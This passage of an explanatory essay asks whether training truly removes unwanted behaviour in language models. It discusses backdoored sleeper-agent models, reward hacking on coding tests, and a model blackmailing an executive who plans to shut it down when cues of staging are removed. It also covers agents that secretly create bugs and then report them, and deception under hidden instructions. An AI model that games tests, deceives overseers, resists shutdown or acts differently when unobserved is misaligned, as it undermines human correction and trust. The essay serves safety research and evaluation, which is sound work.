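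The comparison with extinction is imperfect. The safety training didn't include the trigger, so it was like withholding food from a rat in a box with no lever. Hubinger and colleagues had also deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

Anthropic's model that learned to cheat on coding tests is closer to an ordinary case, because its misconduct spread without anyone directly training that wider misconduct. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, later safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

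Good behaviour can also depend on whether a model recognises a test. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never threatened to blackmail him, but when Anthropic's researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its J-space, it sometimes did. The removal may have affected more than the model's suspicion that the scenario was staged. Still, a developer can't assume that behaviour absent from an obvious test will be absent in real use.

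### Abilities that survive underneath

A behaviour can become extremely rare while the ability behind it stays intact. Wang and colleagues replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for one stage of Olmo's training. Opening a reply with "Chicken" then led the model to reason, and accuracy with that opening rose from 2% to 37%. The probability that the model would open with "Okay" fell from 15% to about one in two million. Yet when the researchers supplied "Okay" as the opening, it worked as well as "Chicken". The model had probably learned to reason after "Okay" at an earlier stage, and nothing in the edited data trained it not to.

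Fine-tuning can hide an ability in a similar way. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models usually added only a minor change on top of their existing abilities. A little more training on a task that needed a hidden ability soon restored it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested methods meant to make models forget facts. After retraining on some of the forgotten facts, the models recovered up to 88% of their original accuracy on others that could not be inferred from them.

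A more lasting method is to train a new network. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first suppressed an ability in one model and then trained a freshly initialised model to imitate its outputs. The new model learned the first model's remaining abilities without the suppressed one, and was harder to retrain in that ability than the first model. This method takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. It also works only if the unwanted behaviour is absent from the outputs being imitated, so a developer still has to suppress the behaviour first.

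### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent an unwanted behaviour from spreading. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Suppose a developer has a collection of excellent replies, but every one of them mentions a goblin. Ordinary fine-tuning on them would make goblins more common everywhere. The developer instead adds "Mention a goblin" to each training prompt. If mentioning a goblin is a simple choice with probability p, each example pushes the model's preference for goblins up in proportion to

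1 − p

If p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its size. The model can also learn to associate the goblins with the instruction, while still learning the replies' other qualities, which the instruction doesn't mention.

This may be why Anthropic's model misbehaved less widely when its training instructions allowed cheating. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned on insecure code, which tends to make them misbehave well beyond coding. When the system prompt during training described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, this wider misbehaviour was very rare once that prompt was removed or replaced with an ordinary one.

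However, the model had still learned the misbehaviour. Telling it "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back fairly easily, though an ordinary model might also behave badly after such an instruction. Better evidence is that telling the model it wrote insecure code brought some of the misbehaviour back, and so did telling it that it wrote secure code. These two instructions have opposite meanings but share their subject and most of their words, and either might appear in a real coding tool.

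Inoculation therefore makes a behaviour depend on a cue, much as extinction makes an animal's not responding depend on the box it is in. It is useful when people are unlikely to give the cue by accident. The developer also has to know which behaviour to ask for, so OpenAI could not have inoculated its models against mentioning goblins before anyone noticed that the reward favoured it.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

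Counterfactual reflection training tries to change which concepts are active in a model before it acts. Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the method in their study of the J-space, reasoned that a model's thinking relies partly on concepts it is ready to put into words. If training changed how the model answered when interrupted and asked about its principles, the concepts in those answers might also guide it without an interruption.

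Researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reward training and had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out part of each. They stopped it at a random point and added a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. The model then wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave. In one example, the model had disabled a form's save function to stop a test from failing, and it identified this as deceptive in its reflection.

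The researchers deleted the principles from the examples and fine-tuned the model on the reflections alone. Training never rewarded or demonstrated better behaviour in the tasks themselves. In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections.

One test used 27 records of agents that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. The model had to continue each record and summarise its progress. The other test gave it 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (open disclosure) to 1 (full deception).

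To see whether the new concepts caused the improvement, the researchers listed words about ethics and reflection that had become more common in the J-space. They then removed the directions for those words, 176 in one test and 63 in the other, from both the original and the trained model.

| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
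|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Roles with hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the bug test, removing the words eliminated most of the improvement and left the original model unaffected, which is good evidence that the training worked through these concepts. The evidence from the hidden-instructions test is weaker. Removing the words raised the trained model's score by 0.18 (lower is better), but it also raised the original model's by 0.10, so part of the rise had nothing to do with the training. The trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of it must have come from something other than these concepts.

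The bug test also suggests that the training left the old tendency in place, because without the added concepts the model was nearly as dishonest as before. Like extinction, the method may add something that holds a behaviour back, and further training that weakened the new concepts might let the behaviour return. Gurnee and colleagues did not measure the effect after later training on other tasks.

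### Checking one unwanted habit

Suppose an assistant begins most of its replies by praising the user's question. Its developer wants to know what kind of habit this is and whether retraining has removed it. The numbers below are invented, but the developer could carry out each step with existing methods.

She first measures the habit in settings where training is unlikely to have rewarded it. In samples of 200 replies per setting, she finds praise in 80% of replies in ordinary conversations, 75% in coding tasks and 70% of replies to questions that rest on an obvious mistake. Each figure is accurate to within about seven percentage points. The habit has clearly spread, and it hardly depends on whether the question deserves praise. If the praise had appeared only in conversations, she would look for a cue there.

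Next she tells the model, "Don't praise the question." If the rate falls to 5%, the habit is easy to override. If the rate stays high, she tries "Begin with the answer", which doesn't mention praise, and checks that the model follows other instructions about how to begin. She needs to see it follow those and still praise the question before she has good evidence that the habit is hard to override.

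She then changes the outcome without forbidding anything. She tells the model that its replies will be scored and that praise, which used to earn points, now earns none. She gives no feedback during the test. If the model stops praising, it is sensitive to the outcome's value, at least when the context states that value. If it keeps praising, she asks it whether praise still earns points. A model that answers correctly but keeps praising is insensitive to the changed outcome, while one that answers wrongly may not have understood the change. She also runs a version in which praise loses points, because a model has little reason to drop a harmless phrase that earns nothing.

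To test whether the model has access to its own habit, she opens a new conversation, so that it can't consult its earlier replies, and asks how often it begins with praise. It answers "most of the time," which is correct, but it may only be repeating what people say about chatbots. So she also asks a copy saved before the habit developed. If both give the same answer, the answer isn't evidence of access. If only the copy with the habit reports it, the model can probably report its own tendency, though not necessarily what causes it.

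If the model reasons before it replies, she trains a probe on its activity from before the reasoning starts and compares it with a text baseline. If the probe predicts praise no better than the baseline, she has no evidence of an early decision. If it does much better, she still needs steering to test whether that early activity influences the reply.

She retrains the model, rewarding replies that start with the answer in all three settings. If replies without praise are rare, she first fine-tunes it on some examples of them, because reward can't strengthen a reply that the model never produces. Afterwards she finds no praise in 200 replies. That is encouraging, but the rate may not be zero. If it were 1.5%, a sample of 200 would still contain no praise about one time in twenty. At that rate, an assistant that writes a million replies a day would praise about 15,000 questions.

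She runs the last test after the model's next round of training, in settings that the retraining left out, such as other languages, long conversations and new system prompts. If praise returns only in some of them, the effect of the retraining was tied to its setting, as extinction is in rats. If it returns everywhere, the later training has probably weakened the new learning or rewarded praise again, and she can check the training data to see which.

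If the praise doesn't return in any test, she fine-tunes the retrained model on a few replies that contain praise, and does the same to the copy saved before the habit formed. If the retrained model picks up the praise much faster, it has probably kept some of the old tendency. If both learn it equally slowly, that is the best evidence so far that the habit is gone, although the two models also differ in other training, and an untested cue might still trigger it.
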